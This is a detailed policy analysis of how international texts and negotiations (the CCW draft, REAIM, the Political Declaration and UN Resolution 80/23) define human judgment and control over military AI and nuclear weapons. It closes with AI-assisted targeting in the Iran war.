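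States will now have to staff both processes. Just Security warned before the conference of "process fatigue", since diplomats already have to follow UN working groups on biological weapons, cybersecurity and outer space. But merging everything into the CCW would subject all of military AI to its consensus rule and leave about a third of UN members without a vote. Moving autonomous weapons into the Assembly would risk losing the major military powers just as drafting begins. For the next two years, programs that recommend targets for an officer to approve will remain outside the CCW's mandate, but states can discuss them in the structured dialogue.

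## What the texts mean by human judgment

States broadly agree that people should stay in charge of military AI, but they have worded this in at least five ways. The texts don't define words such as "judgment", "involvement" and "control", so what an army must do depends on the rest of the sentence in which the word appears.

The table lists the main wordings. The CCW wording comes from the *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft by the convention's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). Campaigners prefer the stricter standard of "meaningful human control".

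| Formula | Where it appears | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| "Responsible human chain of command and control" | Political Declaration, preamble | Commanders who answer for the use of AI in operations |
| "Appropriate context-informed judgments" | Political Declaration, measure G | Training that makes users and approvers able to judge |
| "Appropriate human involvement" | REAIM's Blueprint for Action | People involved in developing, deploying and using AI, to an unstated degree |
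| "Support, not replace" human judgment | REAIM's Pathways to Action | A person's own assessment alongside the software's |
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | CCW draft, December 2025 | Limits that let people anticipate and control a weapon's effects |
| "Meaningful human control" | Campaigners' proposals | No use of weapons that people cannot really control |

Of these texts, the Declaration sets the weakest standard for human judgment. It calls for military AI to be used within a human chain of command, which every army already has, and its measure G covers training. The February 2023 draft also called for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the final text omits that phrase.

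The Blueprint goes further by asking for human involvement, including measures that "relate to human judgement and control over the use of force". "Relate to" is a loose standard, since software that only counted the strikes an officer approved would arguably meet it. REAIM also wanted personnel to be able to understand and "trust" what a system produces. Trust is an odd goal when one of the main worries is that operators trust machines too much.

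REAIM's Pathways to Action has the most realistic wording. Paragraph 12 lists factors that should determine the degree of human involvement, including the system's function, the risks, and the operator's training and fatigue. Fatigue matters a great deal in practice, and neither the Declaration nor the Blueprint mentions it. However, the paragraph only invites states to "emphasise" these factors and doesn't require practical measures such as shorter shifts.

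### Four kinds of rule

These formulas contain four different kinds of rule, which are easy to confuse because all of them mention people.

| Rule | Political Declaration | Blueprint (2024) | Pathways to Action (2026) | CCW draft (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person is answerable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A person is trained | Yes | Partly: personnel should understand outputs | Yes, including practice before operational use | Yes |
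| A person takes part | Not expressly | Yes | Yes, for decision support | Yes: a human assesses the legal obligations |
| A person must decide | No | Nuclear weapons only | No | Not for individual targets |

An inspector could look for a name on the order to check whether someone is answerable, course records to check whether operators were trained, and an approval button in the software to check whether a person takes part. An inspector could find all three even if the program effectively chose every target. If a rule reserved the decision for a person, the inspector would need evidence that the person had actually made it, such as how long the officer spent on each target, what other information they consulted, and how often they said no.

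The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots told the CCW group in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that responsibility can be meaningful only if people have meaningful control over weapons. This seems right for an officer who had no realistic chance of spotting an error. Punishing that officer would assign blame without making the next strike safer. But the argument is weaker higher up the chain of command, because whoever decided how many targets the officer should review did have control and could fairly be held responsible for that decision.

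### How the CCW wording became weaker

"Meaningful human control" and the CCW's formula differ less in their adjectives than in what follows when control is missing. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes a draft from November 2024 that would have prohibited autonomous weapons operating without context-appropriate human control and judgment. The December 2025 draft has no such prohibition. It states that human judgment and control are "needed" to ensure compliance with the law and that states "should" ensure them through measures such as these:

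- Keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations.
- Limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention.
- Make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can deactivate or destroy itself.
- Confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

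Most of this list is specific enough for an officer to turn into orders, unlike the phrase "appropriate human involvement". But the draft sets no numerical limits, so a state could choose a very large perimeter and a very long mission.

Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked for an explicit prohibition on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. The organisation said it would also accept the CCW's own phrase, because the substance matters more than the term. It also objected that the draft no longer required a weapon's effects to be "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using it. By August 2026 a version of that requirement was back in the draft, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*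 (2026).

In the last week of talks, the chair proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records the afternoon delegates spent debating the change. Israel welcomed it because the old phrase could suggest that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army needs. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" in front of it could mean that a machine controls itself. Norway was very sceptical of the new order because it regarded the old phrase as "already a major concession", but it would consider the change as part of a package.

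The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair later told a United Nations preparatory meeting. Türkiye used the new order when it recorded its interpretation of the text that day, so the adopted report probably kept that order.

### Does the law already require human judgment?

Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC believe that humanitarian law already requires human judgment and control. On their reading, a state that lets a machine choose targets without enough human judgment is breaking the law today, whichever texts it has endorsed. The United States does not believe the law requires this, and its reading would let a state use any method that produces a lawful result.

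In the September debate, the ICRC argued that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, though not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. It reasoned that existing rules oblige people to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. For example, a commander who sends a drone to hunt for radars over a city for a week cannot know what will be next to a radar on the sixth day. On the ICRC's reasoning, the commander would need to shorten the mission or reduce the area.

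Pakistan focused on what happens after a person makes a judgment. The chair's proposal allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that the attack would be lawful. Pakistan feared that a state could meet this condition with an honest forecast, even if nobody could restrain the weapon afterwards. Its delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act; the Political Declaration calls only for care.

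Norway, which largely agreed with Pakistan, relied on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The article requires constant care to spare civilians. Norway argued that this means reassessing an attack when circumstances change, so a judgment made before launch is not always enough. Austria also wanted firmer language and proposed replacing "entails" with "requires" in the paragraph on context. Pakistan and Ireland supported the proposal.

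In the United Nations transcript of 3 September, the American delegation asked for the text to state legal principles accurately and to make clear when something was not a legal principle. Israel's delegate said that humanitarian law does not require a human determination for each use of a weapon, and that the text should focus on the legal outcome instead of the process for reaching it. People can exercise judgment earlier, when they design a system, plan a mission and set its limits. In the 4 September transcript, Türkiye added that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law.

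Israel, the ICRC, Norway and Pakistan all agree, rightly, that no one needs to supervise every weapon continuously. Israel's focus on outcomes is less convincing, because some of the law is about process. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. An army that fires without checking breaks that rule even if the building turns out to be a barracks. The CCW draft also records provisional agreement that the law places its obligations on people and states, "not on machines", so someone has to check the target or arrange for it to be checked. The law is much less clear about when that person must act and how much of the work software may do.

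Türkiye, the United States and Israel are not parties to Additional Protocol I, so they have a reason to resist wording that treats its rules as universal. Governments that oppose a new treaty also benefit from reading existing law as requiring little of human operators, because that reading leaves them more freedom. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that Russia and the United States were among the states arguing that existing law is sufficient.

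### A hundred targets in one shift

A concrete case makes the formulas easier to compare. Suppose a program recommends 100 targets to an officer during an eight-hour shift, and 10 are wrong. Without breaks, the officer has 4.8 minutes per target. The next table varies the number of targets and the share of errors the officer catches, and assumes the officer never rejects a correct target.

| Targets per shift | Time for each | Wrong targets on the list | Approved if the officer catches 90% of errors | Approved if 50% | Approved if 10% |
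|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.6 minutes | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 4.8 minutes | 10 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 400 | 72 seconds | 40 | 4 | 20 | 36 |
| 1,000 | 29 seconds | 100 | 10 | 50 | 90 |

The officer's catch rate probably falls as the volume rises, because the officer has less time to check each target. If a commander raised the volume from 50 to 400 targets per shift and the catch rate fell from 90 to 50 percent, wrong approvals would rise 40-fold, from one every two shifts to 20 per shift.

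The list also encourages carelessness. Nine out of ten recommendations are correct, so an officer who checks conscientiously will mostly confirm them, and after a few hundred confirmations it's natural to check less.

The formulas treat this case very differently:

- A "responsible human chain of command" exists in every row of the table, even the last, as long as someone has authority over the officer and answers for the strikes.
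- The duty to train people for "context-informed judgments" is also met in every row if the officer took a good course.
- "Appropriate human involvement" gives a critic something to argue with at 29 seconds per target. But the ministry can reply that the pace was appropriate in a war, and the Blueprint does not settle the matter.
- "Support, not replace" is the most useful of the REAIM formulas here. If the officer approves 90 of 100 wrong targets, the program's judgment has largely replaced the officer's. The same paragraph mentions fatigue, so the critic can also ask about the seventh hour of the shift.
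- "Meaningful human control" would probably rule out the last row and perhaps the third, though its supporters have not agreed on a minimum time or catch rate either.

The CCW formula has the most relevant safeguard, a limit on the number of engagements, but it probably doesn't apply. The expert group spent much of the week deciding when a person counts as having chosen a target. Under its characterisation, a system is not a lethal autonomous weapon if personnel themselves determined the specific target or group of targets. In the United Nations transcript of 1 September, Norway gave the example of a particular convoy of tanks on a particular road. Choosing a category, such as enemy vehicles, would not be enough.

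Israel argued that once personnel have determined the specific target, a human has already made the critical targeting judgment. This makes sense when a person really has chosen the target. But an officer who approves a named building has arguably determined a specific target, even if a program found it and the approval took ten seconds. If the officer is careless, the approval is a formality, yet it would still take the system outside the rules on autonomous weapons without limiting how many targets it can produce.

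Even for autonomous weapons, the chair's September wording dropped the limit on the number of engagements. Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. Norway called it a "very practical" way to keep results in line with what the commander intended, because the weapon would need a new authorisation after a set number of attacks. None of the texts contains a similar limit for decision support, such as a cap on how many recommendations one officer may approve in a shift.

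Existing law may therefore help more than the political formulas in the officer's case. If the ministry could have assigned four officers to a list of 400 targets, it would struggle to argue that it had done everything feasible to verify them. But "feasible" depends on the circumstances, and a court would decide this long after the strikes.

### Missile defence and promotions

Requiring a person to decide on each target, as the officer's case suggests, would not work everywhere. Singapore described an air defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully. If a person had to decide on every interception, the ship or city would be left undefended. Singapore objected to an Irish proposal that people must "retain the capacity to give effect to" their judgment throughout a system's operation.

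Norway replied that the proposal did not require constant control. As Norway reads it, when the law calls for a judgment, people must be able to apply that judgment to the system at that time. In missile defence, most of these judgments come before the attack. Commanders decide where to switch the system on, which objects it may hit and when to switch it off, for example when airliners return to the area. The measures in the CCW draft suit this case well because they limit the weapon in advance.

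The ICRC proposed a restriction that would also allow most missile defence. It wants states to use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships, and never against people. An incoming missile remains a military object for its whole flight, but a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry commuters in the afternoon. A weapon with an outdated target profile would still treat the bus as a target.

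The promotion software that Steene and Jenks describe is the opposite case. The Political Declaration covers it, but the CCW draft and the law of targeting do not. A promotion board usually has weeks, so a person could easily read every file and make every decision. Reserving the decision for a person would have little downside, but the Declaration doesn't require it here or for a strike.

Rules that make someone answerable also work much better for promotions than for strikes. An officer whom the software wrongly ranked last can appeal and be promoted the following year, but nobody can reverse a strike on the wrong house. It would make sense to reserve decisions for a person mainly where mistakes are irreversible and there is time to think. Missile defence leaves too little time, and mistakes in promotions can mostly be reversed, but software that recommends targets hours before a strike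 meets both conditions.

### Experiments on automation bias

How many errors the officer catches is partly an empirical question. The Declaration relies on training, and many governments seem to agree with that approach. The secretary-general's 2025 report from UNODA lists automation bias among the risks that states raised and attributes it to "insufficiently trained human operators".

Horowitz and Kahn tested a related idea in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, some with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most.

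The results do not show that military training fails, because the participants were members of the public and the researchers measured what they already knew instead of assigning them to courses. A course that teaches operators one particular program and its typical errors might work much better than general familiarity with AI. But the results make it risky to assume that any amount of training reduces the bias. A ministry that gave its officers a short introductory course would formally satisfy measure G but might move them to the part of the curve where the bias is strongest.

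In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues studied whether people stick to their own judgment when a machine disagrees. In two experiments, more than 500 people controlled a simulated armed drone. They briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then classified one from memory and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds about two thirds of the time. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

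If the officer in the worked case privately doubted all 10 wrong targets but gave way as often as these participants did, he or she would still approve six or seven of them. The comparison is rough because the participants were not trained operators, saw each image for less than a second, and had nothing else to consult. An officer with five minutes and a second source of information should do better, but at 29 seconds per target, the officer's conditions become uncomfortably similar to the participants'.

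Both studies are from 2024, and neither tested the people or software that armies use, so a ministry can't infer its own officers' catch rate from them. Airport security services test whether screeners notice weapons by inserting fictional images of them into X-ray scans. An army could similarly measure its officers' catch rate by adding known errors to their lists during exercises. It could record how many errors each officer catches at different volumes and hours of the shift, then set workloads accordingly. The Declaration's training measure doesn't require states to collect these figures.

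## Human control over nuclear weapons

The use of nuclear weapons is the only decision that governments in these forums have named and tried to reserve for people. The United States, the United Kingdom and France wrote the main wording for this in 2022. It then appeared in the first draft of the Political Declaration and in the Seoul summit's Blueprint, but not in the final Declaration or the A Coruña text. In 2025 all three governments voted against a UN resolution that demanded something very similar.

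### What the formula covers

The three governments made this promise in a working paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. They said they would keep people in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons (quoted in Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025, *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a SIPRI study).

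"Executing" covers what happens after a leader decides, such as authenticating the order, transmitting it and launching. "Informing" covers what happens before, which could include a great deal:

1. A satellite detects a flash of heat, and software classifies it as a missile launch.
2. Another program estimates how many missiles are coming and where they will land.
3. Analysts combine the estimate with other intelligence, such as whether enemy submarines have left port.
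4. Software ranks the possible responses, and an adviser presents them to the leader.

AI could do part of the work at every step of a decision to use nuclear weapons. A president who hears that 40 missiles will land in 12 minutes still decides how to respond, but the software behind the warning may have largely determined that choice. By including "informing", the three governments accepted that human approval at the end is not enough. Most other wordings on human judgment don't go that far.

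Suppose warning software examines 1,000 ambiguous signals a year and mistakes one in 1,000 for an attack, producing about one false alarm a year. If the chance of a real attack in any year is also one in 1,000, and the software never misses one, then about 1,000 of every 1,001 alarms are false. A president who hears only that the software is right 99.9 percent of the time could easily believe that an alarm is almost certainly real.

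The word "critical" weakens the formula because each government decides which actions qualify. A government could argue that the program in step 1 is not critical, since people check its alarms later. The formula also leaves out conventional weapons, although Su and colleagues warn that AI could help these weapons find and destroy mobile nuclear missile launchers. A state that fears losing its launchers this way has a reason to fire its missiles first.

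In the 2022 paper, the three governments also promised procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". The paragraph does not mention AI, but it is relevant because a leader needs time to question a warning. The Declaration and the Blueprint adopted the paper's sentence on control but not this one.

### Removal and return

In the 2022 paper, three nuclear-armed states used the words "we will" to make a promise about their own arsenals. In the February 2023 draft of the Declaration, the United States changed the wording to "States should", which turned the promise into a standard for every endorser, with or without nuclear weapons.

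Depp reports the objection that agreeing to limits would legitimise the weapons. A rule that a person must decide when to use a nuclear weapon implies that a person may sometimes decide to use one, and a government that considers any use unlawful may not want to sign it. The official explanation was vaguer. According to Su and colleagues, American consultations with allies had suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion". The two explanations are compatible, but neither identifies the states that objected.

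Point 5 of REAIM's Blueprint for Action, from September 2024, repeats this wording almost word for word, with two changes. It no longer specifies who must maintain human control, stating only that "it is especially crucial to maintain" it. It also adds, at the end, "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons".

The legal phrase "without prejudice" means that a government can accept the sentence without weakening its position on something else, in this case the abolition of nuclear weapons. Nobody could then cite the government's endorsement as evidence that it had come to accept those weapons. The nuclear-armed endorsers conceded very little by agreeing to the addition, because the United States, the United Kingdom and France already say that they share the goal of abolition.

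Four nuclear-armed states, France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States, endorsed the Blueprint. Seoul's success suggests that the problem in 2023 was partly the drafting, although the two groups of endorsers differed.

### The Biden and Xi statement

China did not endorse the Blueprint, but two months later, on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

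This is the clearest example in any of these texts of a decision reserved for humans, and two rivals agreed on it. It is much narrower than the 2022 formula because it covers only the decision itself, not the actions that inform and execute it. If software detected an attack, estimated its size and recommended a response, and a president approved it within a minute, both governments could still say they had kept the commitment.

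*Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), a commentary from the European Leadership Network, a London-based think tank, also criticizes the two leaders for not defining how the commitment should work in practice. It proposes that, at a minimum, decision-makers should know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard it. In the false-alarm example, someone would have to tell the president how few alarms turn out to be real.

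### The General Assembly resolution

Mexico raised the subject at the UN in 2025. On 1 December the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Klare describes the resolution as the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in nuclear command systems.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) "demands" human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, whether or not those systems include AI. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice and affirm that AI-enabled systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks these states to inform "relevant forums" of their measures, voluntarily and without prejudice to national security.

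The table compares what the three wordings cover.

| Step | 2022 formula | Biden and Xi (2024) | Resolution 80/23 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software classifies a signal as a launch | If the step is "critical" | No | If the warning system counts as part of the command system |
| Software ranks responses for a leader | If the step is "critical" | No | Yes, if the software is part of the command system |
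| A leader decides | By implication | Yes | Yes |
| A network transmits the order | If the step is "critical" | No | Yes |

Mexico dealt with the worry about legitimacy much as the Seoul drafters had. The resolution opens by calling total elimination the only absolute guarantee against nuclear weapons, and its demands apply "pending" elimination. Zimbabwe (2025) still explained that it had voted in favour "not as a license for any use or threat of use". The United Nations record lists Austria, which had endorsed the Political Declaration without a nuclear clause, among the draft's original sponsors.

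#### Why the authors of the formula voted against it

The nine opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), given jointly with the United Kingdom and the United States, offers one reason for their vote, which is that the text "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. In the next sentence, the three states repeat their own commitment to human control in nearly the same words as in 2022. The United States' separate *Explanation of vote* (2025) adds nothing on this resolution and refers readers to the joint statement.

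The complaint has some basis. The Assembly mentioned benefits only for disarmament and its verification, and not, for example, for telling a real attack from a false alarm. But other governments had the same complaint and did not vote against the text. Australia wanted more on opportunities but supported the text, as recorded in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic record. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

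The wording suggests stronger reasons, though the three governments did not give them. Their own formula requires control only over "critical" actions, and they decide which actions those are, whereas the Assembly demanded control over whole systems. The Assembly also wanted published doctrine, which might reveal where a state uses AI. The phrase "initiate decisions" is also awkward, because a warning system is meant to make a leader start deciding.

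The forum probably mattered too. The Trump administration rejects UN efforts to control AI in general. France and the United Kingdom do not seem to share that view, since neither opposed the Assembly's broader resolution on military AI that autumn. Their objection must have had more to do with nuclear weapons, and perhaps with letting a majority made up of states without them set the terms.

#### Russia and China

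Russia called the resolution premature, arguing that states had no shared definition of AI or of human control, so any commitment would be "speculative" and open to many interpretations. It also said that nuclear-armed states should be the main participants in such talks, and that the subject belongs within a wider discussion of strategic stability. Russia is right that the definitions are missing, and this weakens all the texts. But that is a reason to propose a definition, and Russia offered none when it explained its vote.

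China, India and Pakistan abstained. RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus* (2026) notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China abstained even though Mexico had quoted the Biden and Xi statement in the preamble. The resolution's call to publish policies may explain why. At the October meeting, China objected to a different nuclear resolution partly because it might turn transparency measures into uniform standards. China wants each country to adopt such measures voluntarily, according to its own conditions.

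Some supporters were also dissatisfied. Switzerland found that the text did not say concretely what human control over nuclear weapons requires or how the work should continue. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition in an attempt to win over the nuclear-armed states, which "still elected to turn their back".

### 2026

The A Coruña summit met two months after the vote, and its text does not mention nuclear weapons. RSIS suggested that the Global Commission's binding rule was left out because nuclear-armed states were reluctant. That reluctance explains less well why the Seoul sentence was dropped, since four of those states had accepted it 17 months earlier. Three of the four, France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, also endorsed the A Coruña text, so they evidently did not insist on keeping the sentence.

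The three governments had introduced the formula at the previous NPT review conference, so the 2026 conference was an obvious place to take it up again. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, expected that the 2026 conference might not address military AI directly, according to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public meetings. In July, after the conference, the European Leadership Network commentary still urged the five NPT nuclear powers to develop a common agenda on human control, which suggests that they had not agreed on one there.

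Resolution 80/23 also put the subject on the General Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026. This guarantees only a chance to discuss it. It is unclear whether Mexico sought a second vote in the First Committee.

Outside those two forums, Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders meeting in Rome on 16 July made a more ambitious call, for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. A treaty with that wording would need to define "reckless", because every government will consider its own integration careful.

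At a conference in early December, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright, called for human control over them. No nuclear power attended, according to *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (Periódico Zócalo, 2026). Shortly before the conference, the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto argued that governments in a crisis will have to interpret the behaviour of complex software as well as the intentions of their rivals, a problem that bears directly on "informing". He also acknowledged that AI could identify threats more accurately (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*).

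### Verification

None of these texts includes a way to check whether a state complies, and it is hard to see how one could. Satellite photographs of missile silos don't show which program processes attack warnings. Governments keep their nuclear command systems extremely secret, and even if an inspector could read the code, they could change it the next day.

The Rome meeting called for "fail-safe reviews", in which a state examines its own nuclear systems for weaknesses. According to the European Leadership Network commentary, reviewers would test whether someone could corrupt the data, whether responsibility is clear, and whether people can still interrupt an automated process. States would repeat the reviews as the technology changes. The reviews would make accidents less likely, but a rival would have to accept the results without being able to check them.

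Other measures are easier to observe. The same commentary recommends taking forces off high alert, maintaining crisis hotlines and giving notice of exercises, all of which give leaders more time. If crews need several hours to prepare a missile, they cannot launch it within minutes, even if a program recommends it. The delay doesn't prove that a person will make the decision, but it gives people a chance to discover that an alarm is false.

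Su and colleagues suggest going beyond a "human in the loop" and setting red lines for how far, and in what form, nuclear systems may use AI. A ban on AI in a particular step, such as authenticating a launch order, would be much clearer than a general promise of human control, but just as hard to verify.

### Where nuclear-armed states accept the rule

The choice of forum has affected support at least as much as the wording has.

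| Text | Human control over nuclear use | Nuclear-armed states that accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Working paper for the NPT conference (2022) | Yes | United States, United Kingdom, France |
| Political Declaration, first draft (February 2023) | Yes | United States, as its author |
| Political Declaration, final text (November 2023) | No | — |
| Seoul Blueprint (September 2024) | Yes | United States, United Kingdom, France, Pakistan |
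| Biden and Xi statement (November 2024) | Yes | United States, China |
| Resolution 80/23 (December 2025) | Yes | None voted for it |
| A Coruña text (February 2026) | No | — |

Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have accepted at least one version of the principle of human control, while Russia, India, Israel and North Korea have accepted none. The principle had the most supporters in the General Assembly, where 118 states backed it, but none of them is nuclear-armed.

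Both Depp and the European Leadership Network commentary favour the P5 process, the regular meetings of the five NPT nuclear powers, as the forum for this discussion. It would leave out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, and Depp expects resistance from Russia, which he says champions nuclear systems that "blur the line of human control". But Russia would find it harder to object to this forum because it has argued that nuclear-armed states should lead the discussion.

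The five nuclear-weapon states could start with the sentence on human control that Biden and Xi agreed on, since Russia is the only one of the five that has not accepted some version of the principle. Adopting it would reserve the final decision to use nuclear weapons for a person in all five states, but it would not settle how much software may shape the warnings and advice that person relies on.

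## What states have done since endorsing

The states that endorsed the Political Declaration met once as a full group, in March 2024, and set up three working groups. That process stopped after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Some endorsers have published policies on military AI, but few of these clearly result from the Declaration. In 2026 the United States, which drafted the Declaration, used AI to help choose thousands of targets in a war with Iran.

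### The first plenary

The State Department and the Pentagon held the plenary at the University of Maryland on 19 and 20 March 2024. According to *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI*, an account by CISSM, the university centre that co-hosted the plenary, 161 representatives of 60 countries took part, some online. Breaking Defense reports that 46 of the 60 countries had endorsed the Declaration and 14 came as observers, so eight of the 54 endorsers sent nobody.

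The agenda drew heavily on American practice. Pentagon officials presented their Responsible AI Toolkit, which they had made public in November 2023 as an online guide to applying the department's principles. Other states, including South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands, described their own work on implementation.

The endorsers divided nine of the ten measures among three working groups, leaving out measure A, the general duty to adopt the principles.

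| Working group | Leaders | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Defined uses, testing and safeguards (H, I, J) |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Care, auditable documentation and training (E, F, G) |
| Oversight | Austria | Legal reviews, senior officials and unintended bias (B, C, D) |

Austria took part while also being a leading supporter of a treaty on autonomous weapons, so it evidently did not see the Declaration only as an attempt to prevent such a treaty.

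The groups were to work for a year and report to a second plenary in 2025. Breaking Defense reported that American officials hoped for a plenary every year, each hosted by a different endorser, with workshops and wargames in between.

### After January 2025

There is no sign that the second plenary took place. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* says "the process stopped" with the change of administration. Horowitz and Kahn likewise refer to capacity-building "previously done" under the Declaration. None of the working groups appears to have published a report, so it is unclear how much they finished. The organisers of an undated UN side event, *Delivering Concrete Solutions*, described expert exchanges and capacity-building among the endorsers but named no specific results.

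Other governments still supported the text. In submissions that the UN General Assembly published in June 2025, Japan and Lithuania urged more states to join, and New Zealand noted that it had joined in 2024. Canada's submission, *Canada’s Views on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, mentions neither the Declaration nor the accountability group, which Canada co-led. This is weak evidence that the group was inactive, because the submission is only two pages long, but a government running an active working group would have had good reason to mention it.

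Talks elsewhere did not replace this work in 2025. Bruun and colleagues describe many of that year's discussions on AI and security as exploratory, focused more on terminology and identifying problems than on concrete solutions. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that REAIM could take over the Declaration's capacity-building, and Just Security also suggests that REAIM could fill the gap.

### What five endorsers have published

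Endorsing states promised to release "appropriate information" about how they implement the measures. No endorser is known to have published a regular report for this purpose. The closest equivalent is states' submissions to the UN secretary-general in April 2025, but states wrote these at the General Assembly's request, whether or not they had endorsed the Declaration.

The table lists the main policies and bodies of five endorsers, based largely on those submissions. It separates those created before November 2023, when the Declaration opened for endorsement, from those created later.

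| State | Already in place | November 2023 or later |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Five AI principles (2020); directive on autonomous weapons | Responsible AI Toolkit (November 2023); new AI strategy (January 2026) |
| United Kingdom | Defence AI Strategy and ethical principles (2022) | Instructions on "dependable" AI for defence staff (November 2024) |
| Netherlands | None named in its submission | None named in its submission |
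| South Korea | Data Policy Division in the defence ministry (2022) | Defence Data and AI Committee (2024); Defence AI Policy team (2025) |
| Japan | None named in its submission | Defence ministry's basic policy on using AI (July 2024) |

In the United States, the policy clearly came first, since much of the Declaration's wording is borrowed from the Pentagon. Britain issued its instructions in 2024, after the Declaration, but its government describes them as a way to carry out its own earlier principles. They are still the sort of document needed to implement measure A, because they set out how the people who build and buy AI should apply general principles.

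South Korea has the clearest arrangement for senior oversight. Its committee is the defence ministry's highest decision-making body on data and AI, but the submission does not specify which systems it must approve or whether it can reject one.

Japan provides the best evidence that the Declaration had some influence. Its submission repeats measure H, on "explicit, well-defined uses", almost word for word. The defence ministry's 2024 policy names seven fields for AI, starting with the detection and identification of targets, and treats human involvement as essential. But for managing risks such as bias and misuse, the ministry takes its concepts from Japan's AI guidelines for business, which do not bind the military.

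The Dutch submission discusses testing, training and human judgment at length without naming a national policy, a testing rule or a responsible official. The Netherlands may well have all three, since it briefed the plenary on its policies, but readers cannot check its compliance from this document.

A published policy on military AI is poor evidence that endorsing the Declaration changed a state's behaviour, because states that have not endorsed it also adopt such policies. Norway had not endorsed it by March 2024, but its 2023 defence AI strategy called for well-defined uses, testing throughout a system's life and trained operators. The strategy also required "meaningful human control", which the Declaration does not. Even Russia, which rejects the idea of "responsible" military AI, reports that its armed forces adopted a concept paper on AI weapons in 2022.

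### The Maven Smart System in Iran

The best-documented wartime use of AI since the Declaration is American. The Maven Smart System is a Pentagon program, built mainly by the data company Palantir, that combines information from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted communications on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington think tank, explains how it works:

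1. Image-recognition software marks possible targets, for example with a yellow box on a drone video.
2. A user selects a target.
3. The program ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, by factors such as distance, time and fuel.
4. The user orders the strike and watches the result.

Maven counts as a decision-support system because a person gives the order. Since late 2024 it has included Claude, a language model from Anthropic. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type and rank them by importance. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Washington Post report that the system suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates.

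CSIS reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what had been possible before. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Officials have not published how many of Maven's recommendations people rejected.

There is also no official figure for review time. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI could cut work that took hours or days to seconds, but that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. He did not say how long those decisions took.

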